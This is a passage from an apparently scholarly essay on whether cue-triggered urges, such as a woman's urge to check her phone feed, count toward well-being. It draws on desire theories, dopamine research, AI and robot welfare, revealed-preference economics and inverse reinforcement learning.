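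Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire theorist does have something to get right, namely what the options would be like. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best might have her cleanse her palate between flavors, without having any view about which flavor she ought to prefer. If a person wants something only because she is wrong about what it is like, in a sense she wants the thing she imagines and not the real one. Sobel says informed desires are "more genuinely for their object". He also doesn't think that being informed makes these desires alien to us. Visitors happily ask local people where to eat, although they don't yet desire the restaurants they will hear about. Enoch was not persuaded and restated his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

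Sobel's reply is a good reason to correct any false beliefs Ana has about the feed, but she may know exactly what scrolling is like and still feel the urge. Sobel also claims that informed desires respond to the true nature of their objects. He could use this claim to exclude Ana's urge, since it might be just as strong whatever was on the feed. But a father's wish to be with his daughter may not depend on what she is like either, and that seems a poor reason to discount his wish.

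Other philosophers prefer not to idealize. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that the simple theory can handle desires based on false beliefs, and that we have no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. Heathwood adds that idealizing theories depend on a guess about psychology, because they can explain why a harmful desire doesn't count only if an informed person would lose it. Evidence about cravings suggests that informed people often wouldn't lose such desires.

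Heathwood instead explains harmful desires by the later effects of satisfying them, as in the polluted river case. He thinks a man who dreads the drill would be better off skipping his dental appointment if he were going to die just after it either way. But Ana loses only her reading by opening the feed, so without idealization her urge still counts for 9.

### Whole lives and desires about desires

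Some proposals count only certain desires without requiring the person to be better informed. Parfit proposed counting only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Suppose Ana wants a life in which she reads more than she scrolls. One evening makes almost no difference to whether she gets it, so on this theory it hardly matters what she does tonight. The theory implies the same about each later evening, even if she never reads again.

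Heathwood notes that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also question whether global desires should always prevail over local ones. A woman may have wanted since childhood to spend her life as a surgeon, and still want to, but hate nearly every day of it. It isn't obvious that only her desire about her life as a whole should count.

Another proposal is to count only desires that the person wants to have. Richard Kraut wrote that desire theorists could easily deal with addictions by giving special weight to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. This excludes Ana's urge unless she wants to have it. But it also excludes her desire to read unless she has considered and approved of that desire. Heathwood objects that people who live in the moment don't all have worthless lives, and animals may be unable to have second-order desires. A milder version would ignore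 only the desires a person wants to be rid of. Ana doesn't want to be rid of her urge, so this version would count it.

People can also be wrong to reject a desire. A gay man who grew up among people who despised homosexuality may wish he weren't attracted to men, but a loving relationship with a man could still be very good for him.

A person can also want to have a desire without wanting to satisfy it. Harry Frankfurt described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to take it. If every desire a person wants to have counts, taking the drug would be good for him. Frankfurt distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting it to move one to act, and a desire theorist could require the second. That would exclude the doctor's craving, but it would demand even more reflection from people like Ana, who are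 just reading a book.

### Weighting desires by how long they last

Even an unreflective person's desires can be stable. A furious driver may have a strong but momentary desire to shout at another motorist, while he may want for years, less intensely, to finish writing a book. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that if only a desire's strength at the time of fulfillment matters, shouting does the driver more good than finishing the book. On that view, finishing the book would also benefit him less if he happened to care less about it just before writing the last word.

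Mariqueo-Russell proposes to weight a desire by its average strength over its lifetime, magnified by how long the person has it. Heathwood's version instead weights it by how long the person spends getting what she wants. A ninety-minute football match can give someone 5,400 seconds of getting what she wants, while reaching the top of Everest may give her only one. Under Heathwood's weighting, the desire to reach the summit would have to be thousands of times stronger for satisfying it to do her as much good as the match.

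If Ana's desire to read lasts exactly as long as her evening, the two kinds of weighting give the same result, 1,080 for three hours of reading and 45 for a five-minute urge. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that each extra unit of time should add less than the one before, perhaps eventually nothing, so that a weak desire can't outweigh a much stronger one just by lasting for decades. He doesn't give a formula, but the table shows the results of two simple ones. The last column gives the number of separate five-minute urges that would equal the evening of reading.

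| How time counts | Reading | One urge | Urges that equal the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute equally | 1,080 | 45 | 24 |
| Equally for an hour, then not at all | 360 | 45 | 8 |
| By the square root of the minutes | 80.5 | 20.1 | 4 |

In every row, reading is better than giving in to one urge. But the discount that keeps weak, lasting desires from dominating also makes it easier for repeated urges to outweigh reading. With the square root, a company would need to light up Ana's phone only five times to make the feed better for her than reading.

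We could count the repeated urges as one desire, but that may be worse. Suppose the badge has set off the urge twenty times a day for three years, and Ana has wanted to read this novel for a week. If every minute counts equally, the total is about 985,000 for the urges and 60,000 for the desire to read. Even if we use the square root of the duration, the urges still come out ahead, at about 785 to 602. Mariqueo-Russell could deny that Ana wants the feed when no badge is lit. But he accepts that people keep desires they have forgotten, such as a desire to pay off a credit card, and Dill and Holton think that cues activate a desire that was already there.

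Some brief desires matter a great deal. A woman learns at noon that her father is dying and reaches his bedside an hour later. Even if her desire to see him has strength 10, satisfying it has a value of 10 × 60 = 600, not much more than half the value of Ana's evening with a novel. Using the square root of the duration gives 77.5, still slightly less than Ana's 80.5.

Mariqueo-Russell's theory also has trouble with delay. If a man wants to go for a run at any time before dark, it implies that the run does him more good if he puts it off until evening. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for desires that don't call for immediate satisfaction, and finds it plausible for an ambition like climbing Everest, which can become part of who someone is. He says that when a thirsty person puts off drinking, the frustration of waiting offsets the gain. Neither point makes it plausible that a run does someone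 more good just because he waited.

The case of the dying father is easier to explain. His daughter has loved him all her life, so we can say that reaching his bedside satisfies a lasting desire to be with him when he needs her. A short desire can then matter because of a longer one behind it. But Ana's urge may also have one behind it, if she has wanted for years to keep up with her friends. Whether opening the feed satisfies that desire depends on what her friends have posted, not on how long the badge has been lit.

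## Whether the brain basis of a desire matters to its value

Under these proposals, whether a desire counts depends on whether its object appeals to the person, whether she would still want it if she knew the facts, or how long she has wanted it. A desire could pass or fail these tests whatever was happening in her brain. But much of the reason for doubting that Ana's urge counts came from experiments on dopamine, and it is unclear what those experiments contribute if the tests don't involve dopamine.

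### Why the brain might not matter

Most philosophers define desires by what they do or how they feel, not by their physical makeup. Functionalists such as Hilary Putnam hold that a state is a desire because of its causal role, so very different hardware could produce the same desire, just as a clock can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, give the example of an advanced alien species that makes contact with us. We could presumably learn that the aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether anything in their heads could produce consciousness.

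Heathwood's theory of well-being requires only that people sometimes find things appealing. He thinks it should be compatible with any theory of desire that describes this state and accepts that it exists. Brain research would therefore threaten his theory only if it showed that people are never attracted to anything and only feel pulls of various strengths. His theory would then imply that nothing is good for anyone. No experiment has come close to showing this.

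We also can't infer what is good for someone from facts about dopamine alone. Suppose a scan showed that a burst of dopamine caused Ana's urge. To conclude that the feed does her no good, we would need a further premise, such as that urges caused by dopamine never count. But if dopamine disqualified a desire, very few desires would count. Even a hungry man's desire for his dinner probably depends on dopamine, since the rats that had lost nearly all of theirs never went to get food.

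### What brain findings can change

"Wanting" may refer to two different states, much as "jade" referred to two minerals that a chemist first told apart in the nineteenth century. A new bodily need can immediately change the pull of a cue without changing the value of a goal. A philosopher who asks whether getting what we want is good for us may therefore be asking about two states at once. Both could still matter to well-being.

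Brain research can also show that attraction and motivation vary separately in real animals and people. Heathwood's argument for distinguishing them relies on how we talk about cases like the reluctant visit to a depressed acquaintance, so it doesn't rule out that the two nearly always rise and fall together. The experiments on wanting and liking give us reason to doubt that they do.

Heathwood isn't sure whether someone could be attracted to a thing and have no motivation at all to pursue it, and these experiments don't settle the question. The rats without dopamine may not be an example, because the sugar they liked was already in their mouths, and nobody knows whether the prospect of sugar appealed to them beforehand.

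Finally, brain research can show that an urge arose from causes that had little to do with what the person values, as when stress strengthens Ana's urge.

### Three pairs of desires

Neuroscience could bear on well-being in three ways. A desire's neural origin might determine whether the desire counts. Brain findings might only be evidence of what state a person is in. Or they might give us reason to distrust a desire by revealing where it came from. We can test each possibility by comparing two desires that work in the same way but have different origins in the brain.

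In an imagined case, Marta and Joan both long to sing in a choir. An injury once destroyed some of Joan's dopamine neurons, and surgeons replaced them with an implant that does exactly what the neurons did. Both women look forward to rehearsals and enjoy them, and both would lose interest if the choir became dull. Singing seems to do Joan as much good as Marta. A follower of Millikan might say that the implant has no evolutionary history, and so can't give Joan's state the function that makes it a desire. That seems a better reason to doubt Millikan's theory than to doubt that Joan benefits. If the implant had left Joan unable to feel anything about singing, we might conclude that singing did her less good, but because of her lack of feeling rather than the implant itself.

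The second pair tests whether brain findings can be evidence. Ana and her neighbor Leo both cross the room for their phones when a badge lights up, and both say they like to keep up with their friends. Suppose recordings showed that the thought of the feed sets off activity linked to pleasure in Leo's brain but not in Ana's. That would be a reason to think the feed appeals only to him, and the recordings would matter because they were evidence of this difference in appeal. If the two urges had all the same effects, including on pleasure, there would be no such difference.

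This evidence would be difficult to find in practice. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, for example, could reflect pleasure or only wanting. We would usually learn more by asking Ana whether she enjoyed the feed. Brain evidence would be most useful when people can't answer such questions accurately, as with the cocaine users who didn't know which button they preferred.

In the third pair, two retired men take up painting. Victor started when his sister gave him some paints. Paul started soon after he began taking a dopamine-stimulating drug for Parkinson's disease, of a kind that makes some patients gamble. Both look forward to painting, enjoy it, and would want to continue even if they knew how their interest began. The drug explains why Paul paints, but it doesn't seem to make painting any worse for him. If he dreaded painting but did it all night anyway, it might do him no good, but the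 same would be true of Victor.

Paul's case may still seem suspicious because we often treat wanting something as a sign that we will enjoy it or that it is worth having, and learning that a drug caused the desire makes it a worse sign. But desire theorists think that wanting something makes it good for us, rather than merely indicating that it is. Enoch's challenge to idealization applies here too, because a strange origin can't make a desire mistaken if there is nothing for it to be correct about. Facts about origins are therefore more useful to someone like Pigou, who treated desires only as a sign of welfare. A theorist who idealizes desires could also discount Paul's painting if he would lose interest on learning about the drug, but this would depend on his reaction rather than on the desire's origin.

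Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest giving a desire's origins a larger role. On their proposal, an agent is genuinely attracted to doing something only if it became disposed to do it by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. This would exclude Ana's urge. It would also exclude addiction, because a drug hijacks the system that produces desires, and rote habit, because it involves no reasoning toward an aim.

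This test works better for desires for means than for desires for ends. Ana didn't arrive at her desire to read by working out how to achieve something else. She wants to read for its own sake, and most desire theorists count only desires of that kind. We could instead ask only whether a desire arose normally, without requiring reasoning, but learning to respond to cues is normal, so Ana's urge would pass. A medicine that lifts depression changes what a patient wants by unusual chemical means, so her renewed interest in her friends would fail, though it surely counts.

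### Robots, companies and Vulcans

If a desire's physical basis doesn't matter in itself, beings without human brains might have desires that count. Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford both argue that a being with no consciousness could be better or worse off, because getting what one wants is good for the one who wants it and a being can have desires without being conscious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) likewise finds it plausible that satisfying a desire can benefit someone who doesn't consciously experience the satisfaction, though it notes that some people think such satisfaction matters only for conscious beings.

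Mogensen objects that the argument changes the meaning of "desire" partway through. Companies arguably have beliefs and desires that guide what they do, but "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." Desires in this behavioral sense may well not need consciousness, but satisfying them isn't a plausible benefit. Satisfying desires that involve attraction is a plausible benefit, but these desires seem to involve feelings. Eden Lin concludes from this that only conscious beings can have the desires that count.

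Mogensen, who explains attraction in terms of positive emotion, disagrees with Lin because he thinks emotions can be unconscious. He describes a driver who is fighting to control a car and realizes how terrified she was only after it stops, when she sees her fingernails dug into the steering wheel. He also cites the experiment in which faces shown too briefly to notice changed how much thirsty people drank, but not their reported mood.

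Neither example is decisive. The driver may have felt her fear without attending to it, and Mogensen acknowledges that it is controversial whether we are conscious only of what we attend to. Critics of the experiment suggest that the faces caused feelings too slight or brief for people to notice. Research on wanting and liking also raises the possibility that the faces increased only cue-triggered wanting. In that case people would still have poured and drunk more, so the result may not show unconscious emotion.

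Even if unconscious emotions exist, satisfying desires that involve them might do no good. Mogensen answers this objection with a thought experiment from Kagan. Explorers discover a planet of robots that make art, form friendships and raise families but, according to the best science of the time, aren't conscious. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother rushes up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to go on, because the robots are agents with preferences about their own lives. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but thinks the reason is the robots' emotions. Companies also seem to be agents in Kagan's sense, but few people react this way to breaking one up.

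Mogensen puts little weight on this case, because it is hard to imagine the mother pleading desperately without imagining that she feels desperate. He gives "at least modest credence" to the view that beings with unconscious emotions can have welfare. He is much more confident that a desire counts only if it involves something like positive emotion.

Smithies defends a stricter view in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. On this view, a being can be better or worse off only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act. These attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in their objects. So nothing can be good for a being that can't feel pleasure. Quinn's man with the radios supports the claim that reasons depend on pleasure, since he is motivated to turn the radios on but has no reason to. Smithies thinks that making the man's motivation more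 complex would not give him a reason.

David Chalmers imagines conscious beings called Vulcans, who want to advance science and raise families but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, though a rainforest has no welfare. Smithies also imagines the Blob, a creature that sees red things and thinks about them, but doesn't care about them or about its own survival. Moving red things closer to the Blob would not benefit it, so consciousness alone doesn't seem to be enough for welfare.

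The table shows whether each being could benefit from getting what it wants, according to what a desire must involve in order to count.

| Being | Guiding action is enough | Emotion, felt or unfelt (Mogensen) | A disposition to feel pleasure (Smithies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Yes | No | No |
| Chalmers's Vulcans | Yes | No | No |
| Kagan's robots | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Blob | No, it wants nothing | No | No |

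Mogensen and Smithies disagree only about the robots. Mogensen denies that feeling pleasant is what makes an emotion positive. People enjoy the fear that horror films give them, for example, though fear is a negative emotion. But the audience does feel the fear, so the example doesn't show that an emotion nobody feels could benefit anyone. Smithies's case also has a weakness, because the man with the radios has a single, isolated disposition, whereas the robot mother's concern for her child shapes what she notices, plans and would give up. It is less obvious that she has no reason to act on that concern.

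A theorist could also exclude the robots without taking a view on which desires count. Perhaps satisfying desires benefits only beings that can already fare well or badly, and perhaps only beings with feelings can. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit likewise argues against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that welfare requires sentience.

Neurons do not matter in themselves on any of these positions. A silicon robot that felt pleasure could meet both Smithies's and Mogensen's conditions. The brain would still matter indirectly if only some kinds of hardware could produce feeling, but nobody knows whether that is true.

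### Genuine desire in artificial systems

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, and store their goals and memories as text. In a 2023 experiment, researchers put several agents in a simulated town and gave one of them the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party. On a theory like Stalnaker's, the agent wanted the party to happen.

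Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that most theories of desire allow such agents to have desires. The hedonic theory is an exception if the agents can't be conscious. Another is psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by their roles in an empirical theory of the human mind. Critics call the view chauvinistic, since aliens might then have no desires just because their minds worked differently from ours.

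An agent might have desires but none of the kind that count. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* argues that existing accounts of genuine desire don't fit our judgments about a range of cases, and proposes two theories that fit those judgments better. Both suggest that artificial systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all. If the paper is right, a restriction meant to exclude human compulsions need not exclude the desires of machines. This doesn't mean that every goal of a system with desires would be a genuine desire, or that any existing system has desires.

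Mogensen's restriction might exclude many of them. According to several leading theories, emotions involve sensing the state of one's body, and language models typically have no body to sense, so a fly may be a better candidate for welfare than a language model. When researchers repeatedly simulated a predator passing overhead, flies moved and hopped more with each pass, and took tens of seconds to calm down. Flies given the anxiety drug diazepam were more willing to explore open spaces that they usually avoid. But Mogensen worries that these theories may describe only how animals produce emotions, rather than what an emotion is.

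Building on Daniel Dennett's late work, *Desire homuncularism* proposes a different requirement, that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones, in parts that have their own simple forms of caring. On this view, a language agent whose goal is a sentence in a file might not really care about its party. The requirement concerns organization rather than biology, so a machine with the right parts could meet it. The proposal still needs an explanation of why the parts would affect whether the party was good for the agent.

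People may also doubt that a goal belongs to an agent if a programmer put it there. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, hold that which self a system is depends on its present memories, beliefs and goals and what they do, however it acquired them. They suggest testing whether an agent keeps its commitments when nobody is instructing it and when keeping them puts it at a disadvantage, and whether it revises them in response to reasons.

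Making sacrifices to keep a commitment is weak evidence that an agent cares about it, because addicts can also make great sacrifices to satisfy a craving. Revising a goal for good reasons is better evidence, since cravings often don't respond to reasons. But a being could revise its goals for good reasons without finding any of those goals appealing, as Chalmers's Vulcans presumably do.

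## Reading welfare from choices made under the influence of cues

An economist who watches Ana open the feed can see that she chose it over continuing to read, but not whether she finds it appealing or merely feels pulled toward it. For most purposes, economists think the choice is enough. They rank a person's options by what she chooses and call the ranking her revealed preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) credits this idea to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. If a woman buys tea when coffee costs the same, economists infer that she prefers tea, and welfare economists conclude that she is better off with it.

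### Why economists rely on choices

In *Behavioral Public Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel (2005) explain why this conclusion is attractive. An economist who evaluates a policy tries to choose what each person would have chosen. Few people get to choose between pension systems, but people choose every month how much to spend and save, and economists can use those choices to infer which system they would pick. Relying on choices also protects people from officials, because a government that can judge a choice to be against someone's true interests can make the same judgment about her religion, her reading or her sexual orientation.

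The conclusion assumes, among other things, that people always choose what they most prefer. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this assumption by saying that revealed preference theory "defines the interest of people to be what they do". Bernheim and Rangel reply with the example of American visitors to London, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Taken literally, revealed preference implies that these visitors either love looking left or want to get hurt, even though they would thank anyone who pulled them back.

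No set of choices can refute revealed preference, however, because an economist can always suppose that tastes vary with the situation. Perhaps Ana prefers the novel when the badge is off and the feed when it is on. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that people also have preferences about which options are available, since resisting temptation is unpleasant. If Ana shuts her phone in a drawer, she may only be sparing herself the effort of resisting. To show that opening the feed is a mistake, we need evidence other than her choices.

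### Hot and cold modes

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, used evidence from neuroscience to argue that addicts' drug use is often a mistake. In their model, a person is in one of two modes. In the cold mode she chooses what she most prefers, allowing for the risk that she will lose control later. In the hot mode she takes the drug regardless of what she prefers. Hot episodes are short, and her chance of entering one depends on her past drug use, her way of life and the cues she happens to encounter.

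The model summarizes past use as an "addictive state", which rises when she takes the drug and falls when she abstains. A higher state makes cues more likely to put her into the hot mode and leaves her worse off because of poor health and lost income. In the cold mode she knows all this and plans for it. She may avoid parties, check into a locked clinic or take disulfiram, a medicine that makes people sick if they drink alcohol.

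This could explain why so few people manage to quit. Bernheim and Rangel report that in 2000, 41 percent of smokers stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, but only 4.7 percent lasted more than three months, or about one in nine of those who tried. If a quitter smokes only in the hot mode and has a 2.4 percent chance of entering it on any day, her chance of getting through ninety days without smoking is 0.976⁹⁰, or about 11 percent. A small daily risk could therefore produce the observed failure rate even if every quitter wanted to succeed throughout. But a small daily chance of changing one's mind could produce the same rate, so the figures don't show that relapse is a mistake.

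The model has unusual implications for policy, because a measure can affect the two modes differently.

| Policy | Effect on choices in the cold mode | Effect on the hot mode |
|---|---|---|
| Information about harm | May stop people from starting | Little |
| Higher taxes | Discourage use that people want | Little, but each lapse costs more |
| Making the drug hard to get quickly | Little, since people can plan ahead | Prevents some use, but may lead to a dangerous search |
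| Clean needles and subsidized treatment | May encourage some use | Lapses do less damage |
| Limits on advertising, or shocking pictures on packs | Little | Fewer or weaker episodes |
| Voluntary casino bans, or prescriptions filled the next day | People can still choose to use | Prevents some use |

Economists usually recommend taxing a drug by the amount of harm its use does to other people. Bernheim and Rangel think the best tax may be much lower, because a high one makes addicts poorer without preventing many lapses. By contrast, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi calculated that the best tax on cigarettes is at least a dollar a pack higher than the harm to others would justify. In their model, smokers always give too much weight to the present but still respond to prices, so a tax corrects their mistake.

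The better tax therefore depends on how much cravings respond to cost. Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode is all or nothing, which is probably too simple. *When cues take the wheel*, a review of research on drinking, binge eating, gambling and gaming, reports that cues can strengthen an action, steer people between actions or just capture their attention. These effects differ from person to person. Someone only partly controlled by a cue may still notice the price. If Ana's urge were like the hot mode, a small fee to open the feed would cost her money without stopping her from opening it, and she would do better to have the app hold its notifications until morning.

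### A criterion based on choice alone

The 2004 model assumes that people have true preferences, which they follow in the cold mode. Bernheim and Rangel later tried to do without this assumption in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version published in 2009). Under that paper's criterion, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available.

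To state it exactly, let X be a set of options and d an "ancillary condition", meaning a feature of the situation that may affect what she chooses but that an economist doesn't count as part of the options, such as their order on a menu. Let C(X, d) be what she chooses from X under condition d. Then:

x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) that counts and in which X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

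Suppose Ana can read the novel, open the feed or sort through old emails.

| Available options | Her choice with the badge off | Her choice with the badge on |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, feed | Novel | Feed |
| Novel, emails | Novel | Novel |
| Feed, emails | Feed | Feed |
| Novel, feed, emails | Novel | Feed |

She never chooses the emails when she could have the novel or the feed, so both are better for her than the emails. But she sometimes chooses the novel over the feed and sometimes the reverse, so the criterion doesn't rank these two unless we exclude some of the situations.

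| Situations that count | Novel or feed? |
|---|---|
| All | No ranking |
| Only those with the badge off | The novel is better |
| Only those with the badge on | The feed is better |

The criterion never ranks options in a circle. If the novel were better than the feed, the feed better than the emails and the emails better than the novel, Ana could never choose any of them when she had all three, but she always chooses something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other criterion that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options than theirs. So no other analysis of the same eight choices can rank the novel against the feed without overruling one of those choices.

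Before excluding anything, an economist has to decide whether the badge is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel don't treat hunger as one, because it affects the experience of eating as well as the choice of a meal. They suggest asking whether a condition would stay the same if someone else made the decision. If Ana's sister chose the novel for her, the badge might still glow beside the book and annoy Ana. Her options would then include reading undisturbed and reading beside a lit badge, and her choices would no longer conflict. Reading undisturbed would be better than the feed, which would be better than reading beside a lit badge. The badge is purely ancillary only if it affects Ana's choice but not her experience of reading.

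### Finding a reason to exclude the badge

If the badge is ancillary, Ana's choices give no more reason to exclude those she makes when it is lit than those she makes when it is unlit, although the first exclusion seems natural.

Asking Ana doesn't settle the matter either. In the afternoon, she might say she would rather go by the choice she makes with the badge off. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is one more choice, made in a situation of its own. Ana makes this one away from the feed, so it can't show whether choices made away from it are better guides than choices made in front of it. We could ask her to choose again between her afternoon choice and her evening one, but the same question would arise about that choice and every further one.

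We also can't simply follow the choice Ana makes most often. Bernheim and Rangel argued in a 2005 paper that if hot episodes are very short, a person spends nearly all her time in the cold mode, so weighting her preferences by how long she has them favors the cold ones. This may be true of an addict with rare cravings. But if the badge lights up twenty-five times in an evening, Ana is in the hot mode for 125 of her 180 minutes, and the same weighting favors the feed.

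Some people would also reject the idea that choices made in a cool, unemotional state are more authentic. Franklin and colleagues observe that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A man who plans every Friday to work on Sunday, but always goes to the beach when he sees the sun, may understand himself better on Sunday morning than when he made the plan.

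Bernheim and Rangel propose disregarding choices made in a situation if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options in it. Suppose a man chooses one thing when he hears the options described and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows that he can't process what he sees, they would go by the choice he made after listening. They treat an addict's choices the same way. On their account, the dopamine system forecasts pleasure from cues, and addictive drugs act on it directly, so it learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug will bring. An addict who encounters a cue therefore chooses on bad information, and an economist should look instead at his choices in other situations, such as booking himself into a clinic.

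Ana's choices are harder to exclude on this ground. Her phone is not a drug, and Bernheim and Rangel say that the dopamine system normally learns to forecast accurately for ordinary goods. They also deny that acting on a gut reaction is irrational in itself. To exclude the choices prompted by the badge, they would need evidence that it makes Ana expect more from the feed than she gets.

### Urges without false expectations

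On Berridge's theory, a cue can raise a drug's decision utility (its pull on choice) without raising its predicted utility (how much the addict expects to like it). So even an addict's mistake may not be a false forecast. The two terms come from Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues. In *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, Berridge and Aldridge (2008) call a choice irrational only when its decision utility and predicted utility differ, so they don't call someone irrational for choosing a dull film that she expected to enjoy.

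Berridge and Aldridge illustrate this with two patients who had electrodes in their brains. In the 1960s, researchers gave a young man known as B-19 a button that stimulated his brain. He pressed it voraciously and protested when they took it away, but their reports never quote him as saying that it felt good. Decades later, a woman with a similar electrode stimulated herself throughout the day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She described erotic feelings mixed with anxiety and extreme thirst. An economist who judged her welfare by her choices would have to conclude that pressing the button was better for her than looking after herself. Berridge and Aldridge suggest that both patients wanted the stimulation without liking it, but they admit that the records are sparse and that the electrodes may also have created false expectations of pleasure.

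If Berridge and Aldridge are right about cues, an addict could know exactly how little he will enjoy the drug and still take it. He would not have misunderstood his options, so Bernheim and Rangel's main reason for excluding his choice would not apply. In a footnote, Bernheim and Rangel mention another possible reason, that some impairments stop people from doing what they want. But to apply this to Ana, we would already have to know that she wanted to read, which is what we were trying to infer from her choices.

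An economist could instead exclude every choice whose decision utility exceeds its predicted utility. This would exclude Ana's choice to open the feed if the badge made her open it without making her expect to enjoy it more. But Berridge and Aldridge say that decision utility is especially hard to separate from predicted utility, so the difference would be difficult to measure. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* presents a later formal model of the effects of cues and likewise uses both choices and other data to test the model.

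The rule would also exclude too much. The man who reluctantly visited his depressed acquaintance didn't expect to like it, but he may have chosen what he thought worth doing. Berridge and Aldridge avoid this problem by discussing only decisions people make for pleasure. If an economist applied the rule to every decision, expected pleasure would determine which choices count, and a desire theorist has no reason to accept that.

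### Preference purification

Many behavioral economists try more directly to work out what a person would have chosen without error, as in Gruber and Kőszegi's work on cigarettes. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker a benefit of 10 today and harms his health by 15 later. When he decides, he multiplies everything in the future by a factor β (beta) of 0.6. The cigarette's net value to him is then 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1, so he smokes it. An economist who thinks the 0.6 is an error replaces it with 1, gets 10 − 15 = −5, and concludes that the smoker would be better off without the cigarette.

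With enough choices and a detailed model, an economist can estimate β. The estimate measures how much weight the smoker gives to the future, but it doesn't show that giving the future less weight than the present is an error. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that anyone who insists on revealed preference can say that the smoker's short-run view is as much his own as his long-run view. They think evidence about how the brain forecasts, remembers and pays attention could justify treating some choices as errors.

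Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize this approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's coherent preferences before they become choices. Psychologists explain choices by processes such as attention and memory, and these explanations give no reason to think that such an agent exists. A man in a cafeteria may take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if he knew everything about both and reasoned flawlessly, he might still want whichever he saw first. In that case, there is no fact about which he would choose without error.

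The same could be true of Ana. She may know exactly what the feed and the novel are like, and still want to read when the badge is off and to scroll when it is on. Correcting her beliefs and reasoning would then change neither preference. Philosophers who count only fully informed desires have a similar problem with urges that persist even when a person is fully informed.

Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can purify preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. We can say that the tourist in London would rather have looked to the right without supposing that he has a complete and consistent ranking of everything he might do. We need only know that he wanted to cross safely and overlooked something relevant. This seems right, and it means we can still justify many ordinary policies, such as painting "look right" on the road.

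It is less helpful when nobody has overlooked anything. An economist who still wants to say which of Ana's choices is better for her must appeal to something else, such as how much she enjoys each evening. Hausman can do this consistently, because he regards people's preferences as fallible evidence of what is good for them. Bernheim and Rangel can't in their later work, where they say that choices should guide policy because they are choices, not because they reflect anything else. For a desire theorist, choices matter only as evidence of desires, so she can discount the choices Ana makes when the badge is lit. But she first has to say which desires count, and she can't work that out from Ana's choices.

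## Inferring preferences from imperfect behavior

A computer scientist who wants a machine to act on Ana's behalf has much the same problem as the economist. The machine can observe what she does, and has to estimate from this how much she values the novel and how much she values the feed. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out an approach called inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from an agent's behavior to a reward function, a numerical description of what the agent values. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and finds behavior that scores well on it.

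To infer what a person values from what she does, an algorithm needs a planner, which is a model of how her values lead to her actions, including her mistakes. Suppose Ana spends an evening scrolling through her feed instead of reading a novel. If she always picks what she values most, her choice shows that she values the feed more than the novel, but if she always picks what she values least, the same choice shows the opposite. Economists who rely on revealed preference in effect assume that people always pick what they value most.

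A wrong planner is a bigger problem for some purposes than for others. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that an engineer who only wants a machine to imitate someone can use any reward function that produces good imitations. But a desire theorist, like anyone trying to learn what the person actually wants, needs the right reward function.

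### The noisily rational chooser

Most algorithms assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The usual formula makes the probability of an option grow exponentially with its value:

probability of choosing a = e^(αU(a)) ÷ (the sum of e^(αU) over all the options)

Here U(a) is the value of option a, and α (alpha) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and as α grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose α is 1 and the feed is worth 1.39 more to Ana than the novel. Since e^1.39 is about 4, she is four times as likely to open the feed as to read the novel, so she opens the feed with probability 0.8. If the novel is worth 1.39 more instead, she opens the feed with probability 0.2.

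An observer who starts by thinking the two preferences are equally likely can apply Bayes' rule. Each time Ana opens the feed, the observer multiplies the odds that she prefers it by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. After three openings the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5 percent. But suppose the badge was lit each time, and a lit badge makes her likely to open the feed whichever she prefers.

| | Chance of opening if she prefers the feed | Chance of opening if she prefers reading | Probability that she prefers the feed after three openings |
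|---|---|---|---|
| Badge ignored | 0.8 | 0.2 | 98.5% |
| Badge taken into account | 0.9 | 0.7 | 68% |

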